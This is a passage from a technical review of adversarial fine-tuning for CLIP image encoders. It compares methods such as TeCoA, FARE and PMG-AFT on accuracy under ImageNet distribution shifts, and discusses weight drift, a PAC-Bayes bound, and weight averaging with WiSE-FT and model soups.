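After ordinary fine-tuning, the ViT-B/32 had 60.85% accuracy on ImageNet-R, 16 points more than after TeCoA, and a logit gap of −0.65. The gap was −0.32 after TeCoA and +0.24 in the original model. Judged by the gap, training on attacked images reduced robustness on renditions less than training on clean images did, and TeCoA's lower accuracy reflects a weaker classifier overall.

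That ranking depends on the slope, because the two methods moved ImageNet accuracy in opposite directions. With a slope of 0.76, the changes are −0.67 for TeCoA and −0.76 for ordinary fine-tuning. TeCoA would rank worse if the slope were below about 0.67. Without a line fitted to ImageNet-R alone, one can conclude only that the two losses are similar in size.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the ViT-B/32 had 22.47% accuracy on ImageNet-A, compared with between 5% and 12% after the four adversarial methods. The ordinary and adversarially fine-tuned encoders are all less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so their expected accuracy on ImageNet-A is close to chance. Adversarial fine-tuning therefore reduced effective robustness much more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

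#### How fair the baselines are

Chopra and colleagues ran these four methods as baselines for their own method, GRACE, and report that all the baselines used the same prompts, preprocessing and optimisation schedule. Sharing a schedule removes one difference between the methods, but the schedule may suit some of them badly. The only learning rate in their list of settings is 2 × 10⁻⁴, with 50 passes over the data. GRACE trains small LoRA corrections, which often work well with a high learning rate. If Chopra and colleagues used the same values to retrain the whole encoder for the baselines, they trained FARE at 20 times the learning rate that Schlarmann and colleagues used, and for 25 times as many passes.

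Two comparisons suggest that better settings would have helped. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE on a ViT-B/32 at 4/255, it lost 11.1 points on ImageNet (62.2% to 51.1%), compared with 16.0 points for Chopra and colleagues. Chopra and colleagues also trained TeCoA through LoRA. ImageNet accuracy was then 60.0% instead of 52.5%, and the combined average over three shifted sets and eight other datasets was 45.0% instead of 38.0%. Both versions used the same loss function, so part of TeCoA's poor result comes from the way the weights were updated.

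The absolute accuracies in this comparison are therefore best read as results for these methods without individual tuning. The contrast between FARE and TeCoA is more reliable because it appears in two independent sets of experiments and on three encoders. In each case, FARE trained at 4/255 is less accurate than TeCoA on ImageNet but more accurate on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

### Which shifts lose most

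Accuracy falls most on ImageNet-A in every experiment that includes it. With each method, the two smaller encoders keep very similar shares of their original accuracy on this set. After TeCoA, the ViT-B/32 keeps 16% and the ViT-B/16 keeps 17%. Both keep 18% after FARE and 25% after PMG-AFT, and they keep 37% and 36% respectively after LAAT. At the smaller budget of 1/255, Xing and colleagues' PMG-AFT encoder keeps 41%. Chopra and colleagues found the same pattern on the related set ImageNet-A-Plus, where the ViT-B/32's accuracy fell from 37.92% to 9.86% after TeCoA and to 16.48% after LAAT.

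LAAT has the advantage on these two sets, but PMG-AFT beats it on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch with both encoders. An average over all the shifted sets would hide this difference.

In the one experiment that includes ObjectNet, the logit gap falls by 0.68 on that dataset, the second-largest fall and more than twice the fall on ImageNet-R. The two largest losses are therefore on sets of photographs, so losing the ability to recognize drawings can't be the cause here either.

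Adversarial fine-tuning reduces both accuracy, in percentage points, and logit gap more on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-Sketch for every encoder in these papers. With TeCoA on the ViT-L/14, the logit gap falls by 0.94 on ImageNet-R and 0.24 on ImageNet-Sketch. With FARE on the same encoder, the gap falls on ImageNet-R and rises slightly on ImageNet-Sketch.

Whether the gap falls more on ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-V2 depends on the method and the encoder. With the ViT-B/32, PMG-AFT and LAAT lower the gap more on ImageNet-V2, while TeCoA lowers it more on ImageNet-Sketch. With the ViT-B/16, all four methods lower it more on ImageNet-Sketch. FARE hardly changes the gap on ImageNet-V2 with either encoder (−0.06 and −0.05).

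Measuring the drop in accuracy points changes some of the comparisons. After FARE fine-tuning, the ViT-B/32 loses 17.5 points on ImageNet-V2 and 12.8 on sketches. It also loses 16 points on ImageNet itself, so almost all of the larger drop on ImageNet-V2 reflects a general decline in accuracy.

### Accuracy on shifted images under attack

At an attack budget of 4/255, the original CLIP classifies almost no images correctly on any of these sets. The following table shows adversarial accuracy at that budget for encoders trained at 4/255. The percentages in brackets are adversarial accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is roughly the share of correct predictions that remain correct under attack.

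| Encoder and method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, TeCoA | 44.3% (59%) | – | 41.9% (56%) | 34.2% (63%) | – |
| ViT-L/14, FARE | 33.3% (47%) | – | 40.6% (51%) | 30.9% (54%) | – |
| ViT-B/32, TeCoA | 24.40% (46%) | 17.71% (43%) | 21.01% (47%) | 13.06% (50%) | 0.66% (13%) |
| ViT-B/32, FARE | 13.94% (29%) | 9.77% (25%) | 17.05% (36%) | 11.05% (39%) | 0.54% (9%) |
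| ViT-B/32, PMG-AFT | 26.80% (46%) | 19.70% (45%) | 22.10% (44%) | 14.80% (48%) | 1.12% (14%) |
| ViT-B/32, LAAT | 21.54% (39%) | 15.80% (37%) | 20.40% (42%) | 12.20% (40%) | 1.93% (16%) |

The protection from adversarial fine-tuning extends to renditions and sketches, even though none of the encoders was fine-tuned on such images. A correct prediction on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch is about as likely to stay correct under attack as one on ImageNet, and more likely with FARE. Adversarial accuracy on sketches is low mainly because clean accuracy on them is low.

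ImageNet-A is the exception. Adversarial fine-tuning leaves few correct predictions there, and an attack overturns at least five sixths of them. In Xing and colleagues' results at 1/255, the PMG-AFT encoder keeps 64% of its correct predictions on ImageNet and 68% on both renditions and sketches, but only 45% on ObjectNet and 24% on ImageNet-A. Correct predictions on difficult photographs may be closer to the boundary between two classes, so a smaller perturbation would change them.

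The ViT-L/14 accuracies under attack come from 1,000 images per test set, while the clean accuracies use all images. The standard error is therefore about 1.6 points for accuracies near 50%, so the 1.3-point difference between TeCoA and FARE on ImageNet-R could be chance. At a test budget of 2/255, FARE trained at 4/255 reaches 61.6% on ImageNet-R, compared with 59.2% for TeCoA, but TeCoA leads by 8 points on ImageNet.

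These figures also depend on the strength of the attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) cites a large study in which AutoAttack found lower robustness than originally reported for almost all defences. Xing and colleagues used ten-step PGD on the shifted sets. On ImageNet, where they also report AutoAttack, the PMG-AFT encoder's adversarial accuracy is 39.42% under PGD and 37.17% under AutoAttack. A similar drop of about two percentage points on the shifted sets would not change the overall pattern, but it would remove much of the 3% that remains on ImageNet-A.

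#### How common attacks must be for hardening to pay off

A hardened encoder gets more attacked images right and, on most shifted sets, fewer clean ones. Whether it makes fewer mistakes in total depends on how many images an attacker has perturbed. Let *c* be the clean accuracy that hardening costs and *a* the adversarial accuracy that it gains. If a share *q* of the images is under attack, hardening raises overall accuracy when *qa* exceeds (1 − *q*)*c*, which means

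$$q>\frac{c}{a+c}$$

The next table applies this to Xing and colleagues' PMG-AFT encoder, with attacks at 1/255.

| Test set | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Adversarial accuracy gained (points) | Share of attacked images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2.6 | 20.0 | 11% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.2 | 34.6 | 13% |
| ObjectNet | 11.8 | 9.5 | 55% |
| ImageNet-A | 17.4 | 2.9 | 86% |

The calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful. A mistake that an attacker has chosen may do far more harm than an ordinary one, which would lower the required share.

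For the ViT-L/14 on ImageNet-R, the share of images that must be attacked for hardening to break even on accuracy is 4% with FARE and 12% with TeCoA when training and attack both use a budget of 2/255. At 4/255, the shares rise to 16% and 25%. For the ViT-B/32 hardened with TeCoA at 4/255, the share is 54% on ImageNet-R. It is 98% on ImageNet-A, because hardening lowers clean accuracy by 27.6 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 0.7 points.

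## Why hardening the encoder costs accuracy on shifted images

Adversarial fine-tuning trains the encoder on ImageNet and perturbs the training images, and either could lower accuracy on shifted images. More varied training images should help if the problem is ImageNet, but they may not be enough if the problem is the perturbations.

### The cost of ImageNet and the cost of the perturbations

Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned the same encoders with and without perturbations, so their results roughly separate the effect of training on ImageNet from the effect of the perturbations. The first is the change from the original CLIP to the encoder after ordinary fine-tuning. The second is the change from that encoder to TeCoA, which also trains on ImageNet labels but adversarially perturbs every image. The table gives these changes in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

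| Test set | ViT-B/32: ImageNet training | ViT-B/32: perturbations | ViT-B/16: ImageNet training | ViT-B/16: perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +11.5 | −22.3 | +13.0 | −14.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | +7.3 | −22.7 | +8.7 | −18.3 |
| ImageNet-R | −8.0 | −16.3 | −12.0 | −8.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +1.9 | −17.5 | −3.2 | −13.0 |
| ImageNet-A | −10.2 | −17.4 | −13.5 | −28.1 |
| Eight other datasets | −2.1 | −18.5 | +6.6 | −22.3 |

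The perturbations reduced accuracy more than the ImageNet training did in every row except ImageNet-R with the ViT-B/16. The split between these two effects is doubtful for sketches with the ViT-B/32, because it relies on the 43.34% figure, which may be a copying error. If ordinary fine-tuning actually lowered accuracy on sketches, as it did for the other models, the perturbations would account for less of the total 15.6-point loss.

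The two effects are not strictly additive. TeCoA starts from the original CLIP, so no encoder went through ordinary fine-tuning and then adversarial training. The perturbation columns compare two separately trained encoders, and training on ImageNet may harm an encoder differently when the images are adversarially perturbed. Separating the two effects exactly would also require an encoder hardened on images as varied as those in CLIP's pretraining, and Chopra and colleagues did not train one.

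How much of the accuracy loss comes from the adversarial perturbations and how much from ImageNet training also depends on how training updates the weights. When Chopra and colleagues retrained the whole ViT-B/32, the perturbations lowered average accuracy across three shifted sets and the eight other datasets by 18.6 points, and ImageNet training lowered it by 0.9. With LoRA, the drops were 10.0 and 2.4 points.

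Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, made a similar comparison with encoders fine-tuned on TinyImageNet. The supplement to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* gives these clean accuracies:

| Encoder | TinyImageNet | ImageNet | Average of 16 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 57.64% | 59.69% | 61.51% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.06% | 54.24% | 55.80% |
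| TeCoA, 1/255 | 70.86% | 34.89% | 40.25% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 63.84% | 27.76% | 35.57% |

Fine-tuning with perturbations of only 1/255 lowers average accuracy across the 16 datasets by 15.6 points, and raising the budget to 4/255 lowers it by another 4.7. The datasets include ImageNet but none of its shifted versions, so the table supports only the general pattern that adversarial fine-tuning lowers accuracy more than further training on clean photographs does.

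Accuracy and effective robustness lead to different conclusions about renditions. For both the ViT-B/32 and the ViT-B/16, the logit gap on ImageNet-R is less negative after TeCoA than after ordinary fine-tuning. The ViT-B/16's gap falls from +0.47 to −0.82 with ordinary fine-tuning but only to −0.41 with TeCoA. By this measure, ImageNet training causes all of the loss of robustness to renditions, and the perturbations reverse part of it. If the gap is calculated with a slope of 0.76 instead of 1, the reversal shrinks to 0.09 for the ViT-B/32 and 0.23 for the ViT-B/16. On sketches, the reversal is about 0.2 with a slope of 1 and close to zero with a slope of 0.76.

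On ImageNet-A, the perturbations cause most of the accuracy loss for both encoders. The losses on renditions and on difficult photographs therefore seem to have different causes.

### Adversarial training without CLIP's pretraining

Older results for models trained only on ImageNet show how perturbations affect a model with no web-scale pretraining to forget. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2023) compared Vision Transformers trained in different ways. AdvProp, in the last column, trains on clean and attacked images together but gives each kind its own normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal features.

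| Test set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.64% | 76.88% | 83.39% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.42% | 64.81% | 73.17% |
| ImageNet-R | 47.94% | 55.76% | 53.04% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 34.43% | 40.11% | 39.25% |
| ImageNet-A | 28.03% | 12.35% | 34.81% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by 7.8 points on renditions and 5.7 on sketches, even though accuracy on ImageNet fell by 5.8. A likely reason for the gains is that adversarially trained models depend less on texture and more on shape. On test images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, accuracy in recognising the shape rose from 30.47% to 59.45%.

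Perturbations are therefore unlikely to be inherently bad for recognising drawings. CLIP differs because it is already good at recognising renditions before fine-tuning, probably because it saw many of them in pretraining. Training on ImageNet can erase that ability, and a stronger preference for shape may restore only a little of it. This would explain why the logit gap on ImageNet-R is less negative after TeCoA than after ordinary fine-tuning, but no one has tested it on these encoders.

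Training on attacked images lowers accuracy on ImageNet-A with or without CLIP's pretraining. The ImageNet-trained model lost more than half of its accuracy on this set. Forgetting web images can't explain that loss, because the model was never trained on them.

The results from 2020 were also mixed. Taori and colleagues found that most of the interventions they tested did not improve robustness to natural shifts, but adversarially trained models did show effective robustness on video frames. The effect depends on both the type of shift and the training recipe. Croce and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images only when researchers carefully chose the perturbation size.

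AdvProp improved accuracy on all five test sets in the table, including ImageNet-A, so training on attacked images can help with natural shifts. But its clean-image layers specialise in unattacked images, so these gains aren't evidence that a model can resist attacks and keep the same accuracy.

Adversarial training may reduce accuracy on unusual photographs because it can make a model rely more on spurious features, which are cues that correlate with the class without being part of the object. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) make this theoretical argument in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. For example, a model that relies on grass to recognize cows does worse when the cow stands on a beach.

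Moayeri and colleagues find that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features when the attacker is constrained by the L1 or L2 norm, which limits the total size of a perturbation. With the max-norm, which CLIP's hardening methods use, this happens only if the spurious features have a larger scale than the core features. Suppose a core feature has a value of 1 and a spurious one 3, and an attacker can change each by 0.5. The attacker can remove half of the core signal but only a sixth of the spurious one, so training favours the spurious feature.

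This explanation fits the large accuracy losses on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects in unusual settings. It remains a hypothesis for CLIP because the experiments described here do not measure how much the hardened encoders rely on backgrounds.

### Class labels

FARE keeps more accuracy on renditions and sketches than TeCoA. Unlike TeCoA, FARE does not use labels, and it ties the encoder to the original embeddings. Either difference could explain FARE's advantage, so this comparison does not show that labels cause the loss of accuracy.

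The exact measure of distance seems to matter little. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced FARE's squared L2 distance with the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the embeddings. The ViT-B/32's clean accuracy changed by only 0.1 points on ImageNet and did not change on average over 13 other datasets.

Adding FARE's target to TeCoA's loss would better test the role of labels. PMG-AFT comes closest to this combination, because it trains with labels and ties the encoder to the original model's predictions. In Chopra and colleagues' results for the ViT-B/32, the logit gap on ImageNet-R fell by 0.57 with both PMG-AFT and TeCoA, and by 0.22 with FARE. This suggests that labels contribute to the loss of robustness, but the evidence is weak because PMG-AFT preserves only class probabilities, taken from the original model's outputs on attacked images.

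FARE shows that adversarial fine-tuning can reduce accuracy on shifted images even without labels. With a perturbation budget of zero, TeCoA would become ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, but FARE would leave the encoder unchanged, because the original encoder already reproduces its own embeddings and the loss starts at zero. FARE's drop in accuracy must therefore come from making the encoder resist attacks on ImageNet photographs.

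### How far the weights move

If fine-tuning distorts good pretrained features, as Kumar and colleagues argued, encoders whose weights move further from the original should lose more accuracy. Chopra and colleagues measured this movement as relative weight change, or drift. For the ViT-B/32, drift was 0.47 with TeCoA, 0.43 with FARE, 0.41 with LAAT, 0.38 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.13 with PMG-AFT and 0.08 with WiSE-FT, which averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. They report a correlation of −0.82 between drift and zero-shot accuracy, and conclude that staying close to the original weights is critical for keeping pretrained knowledge.

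Their own accuracy tables weaken this conclusion. They write that methods with a drift above 0.30 lose more than 15% of zero-shot accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning had a drift of 0.38, but its average accuracy on the eight other datasets fell by only 2.1 points. PMG-AFT had about a third of that drift but lost 14.1 points.

Four of their methods allow a more direct comparison. Like ordinary fine-tuning, TPGM trains on clean images, but it limits how far the weights can move. The table gives average accuracy on the eight other datasets, with drift in brackets.

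| | Small drift | Large drift |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training images | TPGM: 58.2% (0.11) | Ordinary fine-tuning: 57.2% (0.38) |
| Attacked training images | PMG-AFT: 45.2% (0.13) | LAAT: 43.5% (0.41) |

When drift is similar, methods that train on attacked images are 13 to 14 points less accurate than those that don't. When the type of training image is the same, methods with large drift are only 1 to 2 points less accurate than those with small drift. On ImageNet-R, the differences are 12 to 14 points for attacks and 1 to 4 points for drift. The methods also differ in other ways, so these figures are only rough estimates of each factor's effect, but drift alone clearly doesn't explain the losses.

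The correlation between drift and accuracy is also weaker when recalculated from the published averages. Across the eight methods with a reported drift, it is −0.71 for the eight other datasets and −0.69 for ImageNet-R. TeCoA, FARE and LAAT combine large drift with adversarial training, so their results would produce a negative correlation even if the attacks used in training, rather than the drift, caused most of the damage.

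Small drift may still help, although PMG-AFT shows that it is not sufficient. GRACE, Chopra and colleagues' method, trains on attacked images, has a drift of 0.09 and keeps an average accuracy of 59.61%. Total distance also doesn't capture the direction of the change, so two encoders can move equally far while only one changes the features needed for sketches.

### Changes in feature geometry

Chopra and colleagues also looked for changes in how embeddings of the same class are arranged. For each class, they took 100 ImageNet images, 100 shifted images and 100 attacked images, scaled every embedding to length one, and averaged the embeddings in each group to get its centroid. Centroid alignment is the similarity between the ImageNet centroid and the centroid of the shifted or attacked images. A low value means that, for example, drawings of dogs have moved away from photographs of dogs in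 the embedding space.

Their other measure is local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates in how many directions the embeddings spread around a given point. For an embedding *z*, let *r*ⱼ be the distance to its *j*-th nearest neighbour. With *k* = 20 neighbours,

$$\mathrm{LID}(z)=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

If the points lie along a line, the nearest ones are much closer than the twentieth, and LID is low. In a space with many dimensions, most neighbours are about equally far away, so the ratios of their distances are close to one, the logarithms of those ratios are close to zero, and LID is high. Chopra and colleagues subtract the LID of ImageNet images from that of shifted images, and treat a large increase as a sign that the class has become less compact.

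The table sets their measurements for shifted images beside the average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Method | Centroid alignment | Increase in LID | Average shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.84 | 2.7 | 55.98% |
| WiSE-FT | 0.91 | 1.1 | 56.06% |
| TeCoA | 0.78 | 4.7 | 37.18% |
| GRACE | 0.89 | 1.8 | 54.41% |

TeCoA has the worst values on both measures and by far the lowest accuracy, as the explanation predicts. But the apparent relationship depends almost entirely on TeCoA, because the other three methods don't follow the pattern. WiSE-FT has much better alignment than ordinary fine-tuning and almost the same accuracy, while GRACE has better alignment and slightly lower accuracy.

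The measurements also don't include the original CLIP, so they don't show how much of the misalignment TeCoA caused. Even perfect alignment wouldn't guarantee accuracy, because an encoder that gave every image the same embedding would be perfectly aligned but unable to distinguish any classes. A more informative measure would compare each shifted centroid with the centroids of competing classes as well as that of its own class.

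### What the PAC-Bayes bound establishes

Chopra and colleagues connect drift and feature geometry through a PAC-Bayes bound. Such a bound limits a model's loss on new data, using its training loss and how far it has moved from a starting point chosen before training. With θ₀ for the original weights and θ for the fine-tuned ones, their version is

$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta)\le\hat R(\theta)+\underbrace{\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}+\frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2n}}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2R_{\text{rob}}(\theta)\big]}_{\text{sharpness}}+\underbrace{\max_{s,t}d(\mathcal D_s,\mathcal D_t)+\lambda^*}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

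The left side of the bound is the highest of the model's expected losses on ImageNet, shifted and attacked images. On the right, *R̂* is the loss on the *n* training images, σ is the size of the random noise added to the weights in the argument, and 1 − δ is the probability that the bound holds. Sharpness measures how steeply the loss curves upward when the weights change. The mismatch term combines the largest difference *d* between the three kinds of images with λ*, the lowest combined error a single model could achieve on all three.

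The bound suggests controlling drift, sharpness and mismatch during training, but it doesn't show that any of them causes the drop in accuracy. A large bound allows a high loss but doesn't require one, so a model can drift far and still do well. Chopra and colleagues never calculate the bound for an encoder. They measure related quantities, such as relative drift, and describe the mismatch between image types as intractable for neural networks.

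The derivation also has gaps. The proof starts from a standard inequality with a square root over the drift term, but the final bound omits the root. If the quantity under the root is 0.01, its root is 0.1, so the omission makes the bound much tighter than the proof justifies. A supporting lemma replaces the mismatch with differences in the mean and covariance (a measure of spread) of each class's embeddings. Two sets of embeddings can have the same mean and covariance but different distributions, so the lemma does not hold in general.

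The comparison between methods also gives the theory limited support. Chopra and colleagues list ordinary fine-tuning as controlling none of the theory's terms, and PMG-AFT as controlling drift and mismatch and partly controlling sharpness. Under the theory, PMG-AFT should therefore do better on shifted images, but it averages 41.63% on the three sets, against 55.98% for ordinary fine-tuning. TeCoA's loss surface is about half as sharp as that of ordinary fine-tuning, measured along its steepest direction, yet TeCoA is much less accurate. The bound is best read as motivation for a training method rather than as an explanation of the measured drops in accuracy.

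### Lost sensitivity to small changes

A hardened encoder has to ignore small changes to pixels, and it might also ignore small details that help to identify an object. Xing, Zhao and Sebe measured how much an encoder *f* responds when random noise *n* changes each pixel value of a clean image *x* by at most ε:

$$S(x)=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|_2}{\|f(x)\|_2}$$

A value of 0.1 means that the noise moves the embedding by a tenth of its length. For small noise, the change in the embedding is roughly *Jn*, where the matrix *J* contains the response of each embedding entry to each pixel. If the noise is uniform between −ε and ε, the average squared change is

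$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jn\|_2^2=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\,\|J\|_F^2$$

*S* therefore measures the encoder's overall sensitivity to pixel changes in all directions. According to the supplement to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, adversarial fine-tuning reduces *S* "by orders of magnitude". Ordinary fine-tuning also reduces it somewhat, and FARE preserves more of it than TeCoA or PMG-AFT. Xing, Zhao and Sebe argue that this insensitivity protects the encoder from attacks but makes it less expressive.

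Clean accuracy in their experiments is consistent with that view, since the less sensitive encoders were also less accurate. Averaged over the 16 datasets, accuracy was 61.51% for the original CLIP, 55.80% after ordinary fine-tuning, 51.02% after FARE, 42.30% after PMG-AFT and 40.25% after TeCoA. The last three are adversarial methods, each used here with a training budget of 1/255.

A weak response to random noise doesn't prove that an encoder has stopped using fine detail. Noise has no consistent structure, while fur and feathers form regular patterns, so an encoder could learn to ignore noise and still respond to those patterns. Reduced sensitivity to noise also follows almost directly from the training objective. FARE, for example, penalises changes in the embedding under the worst perturbation within the budget, which should also reduce changes under random noise.

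No one has linked the measurement to a shifted version of ImageNet. Xing, Zhao and Sebe used 100 random images from each of their 16 datasets. Those datasets do not include ImageNet-A or any sketches or renditions of ImageNet classes. Lost detail could help explain why accuracy falls so much on difficult photographs, and why the logit gap falls less on sketches, which contain little fine texture. To test this, researchers could blur the shifted images to remove fine detail. If hardened encoders already ignore that detail, blurring should lower their accuracy less than it lowers the original CLIP's.

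## Averaging the hardened model with the original

If adversarial fine-tuning damages features that CLIP already had, moving the weights part of the way back to their original values might repair them. WiSE-FT does this for ordinary fine-tuning, without further training. With a hardened encoder, however, this also moves the weights towards those of a model that almost any attack can fool.

### A line between two sets of weights

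WiSE-FT has two steps. Wortsman and colleagues first fine-tune CLIP in the ordinary way, which turns the original weights θ₀ into new weights θ₁. They then replace every weight with an average of its old and new values:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

Setting α to 0 gives the original model and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.30 to 0.50, that weight is 0.40 at α = 0.5. The result is one network the same size as the original, so it takes no longer to classify an image. Trying another α requires a new test but no new training.

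These are the 2021 results for OpenAI's largest CLIP model, with the whole model fine-tuned on ImageNet:

| Test set | Original | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Best α for the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% | 72.1% |
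| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% | 81.0% |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% | 77.4% |

At α = 0.5, the averaged model is more accurate than both the original and the fine-tuned model on every test set. The largest gain over the fine-tuned model is 14.5 points, on ImageNet-A. The last column uses the α that maximises accuracy in each row, so no single model reaches all of its figures. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. In this table, accuracy at α = 0.5 is at most 1.1 points lower than at the best α.

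Setting α = 0.5 also raised accuracy on six further shifts, including satellite images, wildlife photographs and video frames, by between 1.7 and 23.2 points over the fine-tuned model. It lowered accuracy on the unshifted images by at most 0.3 points. For another model, BASIC-L, it recovered more than 7 of the roughly 8 points of average accuracy under shift that were lost in fine-tuning.

Averaging also makes the learning rate less important. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 at a rate high enough to reduce its robustness considerably, then varied α. The resulting models were as good as or better than any they could get by changing the learning rate, the number of epochs or other settings, including a penalty on the distance between the new weights and the original ones. Keeping the weights close during training was therefore less effective than averaging them afterwards.

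### Why averaging weights can work

A neural network is not linear in its weights, so halfway weights need not produce halfway behaviour. A very small network shows how badly averaging can go wrong. Let relu(*x*) be *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden units can compute

$$f(x)=1\cdot\mathrm{relu}(1\cdot x)+(-1)\cdot\mathrm{relu}(-1\cdot x)=x$$

Swapping the two units changes the order of the weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) in both layers, but the network still computes *x*. Averaging the two sets of weights makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Two networks trained from separate random starting points are unlikely to arrange their units in the same order. Wortsman and colleagues note that the average of such networks is no more accurate than a random classifier.

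Fine-tuning begins from the original weights, so each unit usually keeps its place. The simplest case is fine-tuning that changes only the final classifier. The encoder is then the same at both ends of the line, and averaging weights is exactly the same as averaging outputs:

$$f(x,\theta_\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,f(x,\theta_0)+\alpha\,f(x,\theta_1)$$

Averaging two models' outputs favours the more confident model. Suppose the original model scores "dog" 4 points above "wolf" for a sketch, while the fine-tuned model scores "wolf" 1 point above "dog". An equal average puts "dog" ahead by 1.5. Wortsman and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between a model's highest and second-highest scores. The original CLIP was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow the more accurate model on each. ImageNet-V2 was an exception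 when the models disagreed, probably because its photographs are so similar to ImageNet's.

When fine-tuning changes the whole encoder, averaging weights only approximates averaging outputs. For a fixed image, let *h*(α) be one of the network's outputs at the point α on the line. If the network is smooth, the standard error bound for linear interpolation gives

$$\big|h(\alpha)-[(1-\alpha)h(0)+\alpha h(1)]\big|\le\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\max_{0\le s\le1}|h''(s)|$$

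The second derivative *h*″ measures how much the output curves along the line between θ₀ and θ₁. For a given curvature of the network, it grows with the square of the distance between them, so doubling the distance can make the approximation four times worse. Averaging is most likely to work when fine-tuning has not moved the weights far or when the network's outputs change almost linearly between the two models.

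Wortsman and colleagues tested this indirectly, using accuracy. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, they found that

$$\mathrm{acc}(\theta_\alpha)\ge(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{acc}(\theta_0)+\alpha\,\mathrm{acc}(\theta_1)$$

for every α. The right-hand side is the accuracy of a system that chooses between the two models at random for each image, using the fine-tuned one with probability α. Weight averaging did at least as well as this random choice and often better than either model. The result is an observation about these models, and Wortsman and colleagues describe the exact shape of the loss between them as an open problem.

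### Higher accuracy, lower effective robustness

An averaged model can be more accurate on shifted images than the original CLIP and still have lower effective robustness. Crabbé and colleagues varied α for all the CLIP models in their study. With models pretrained on OpenAI's data or on LAION, accuracy on shifted images often peaked between the original model (α = 0) and the fine-tuned one (α = 1), while effective robustness fell gradually over the whole range.

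In the 2021 results, the averaged model at α = 0.5 has a mean accuracy on the shifted sets 3.5 points higher than the original model's. But its ImageNet accuracy also rises, from 76.6% to 86.8%, and a standard model with that gain would improve by almost 13 points on the shifted sets, according to the line fitted by Crabbé and colleagues. Effective robustness therefore falls from about 38 points to 28, compared with 21 for the fine-tuned model.

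Effective robustness is useful for identifying what fine-tuning has damaged, but it is a poor way to choose α. For these models, maximizing it would always mean choosing the original CLIP, even when an averaged model classifies more photographs and more sketches correctly.

CLIP models with weaker pretraining, on YFCC-15M and CC-12M, behaved differently. Their accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets rose steadily as the average moved towards the fine-tuned model, so averaging offered no gain in accuracy, although effective robustness peaked at α = 0.4. Crabbé and colleagues attribute the difference to the original models' low accuracy. Averaging can still help when the original model is weak, however. Wortsman and colleagues used it to improve on the fine-tuned model for satellite and wildlife images, on which the original CLIP had less than 30% accuracy.

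Kurtosis, the measure of unusually large embedding entries, closely tracked effective robustness as the average shifted between the original and hardened models. This supports using kurtosis as a warning sign of lost robustness.

### Model soups

WiSE-FT averages one fine-tuned model with the original. A model soup, proposed by Wortsman et al. in 2022, averages several models fine-tuned from the same starting point with different settings. Roschkowski (2025) describes two recipes in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*. A uniform soup gives every model the same weight. A greedy soup starts with the model that is most accurate on a validation set, tries adding the others in order of accuracy, and keeps each one only if the averaged model improves.

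If the validation set contains only clean ImageNet photographs, a greedy soup may leave out a model that would have improved accuracy on sketches or attacked images. For hardened models, the validation set would also need shifted and attacked images.

### Soups of adversarially trained classifiers

Croce and colleagues made model soups by averaging the weights of models with different kinds of robustness. These were ImageNet classifiers, not CLIP models, so the results don't show whether weight averaging works for CLIP.

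They started with a ViT-B/16 trained against attacks with a max-norm budget of 4/255. Separate copies were then fine-tuned for other purposes. One learned to resist attacks bounded by the L2 norm, and another learned to resist attacks bounded by the L1 norm. A third copy trained for 100 epochs on clean images. With θ¹ to θ⁴ for the original robust model and its three copies, the soup is

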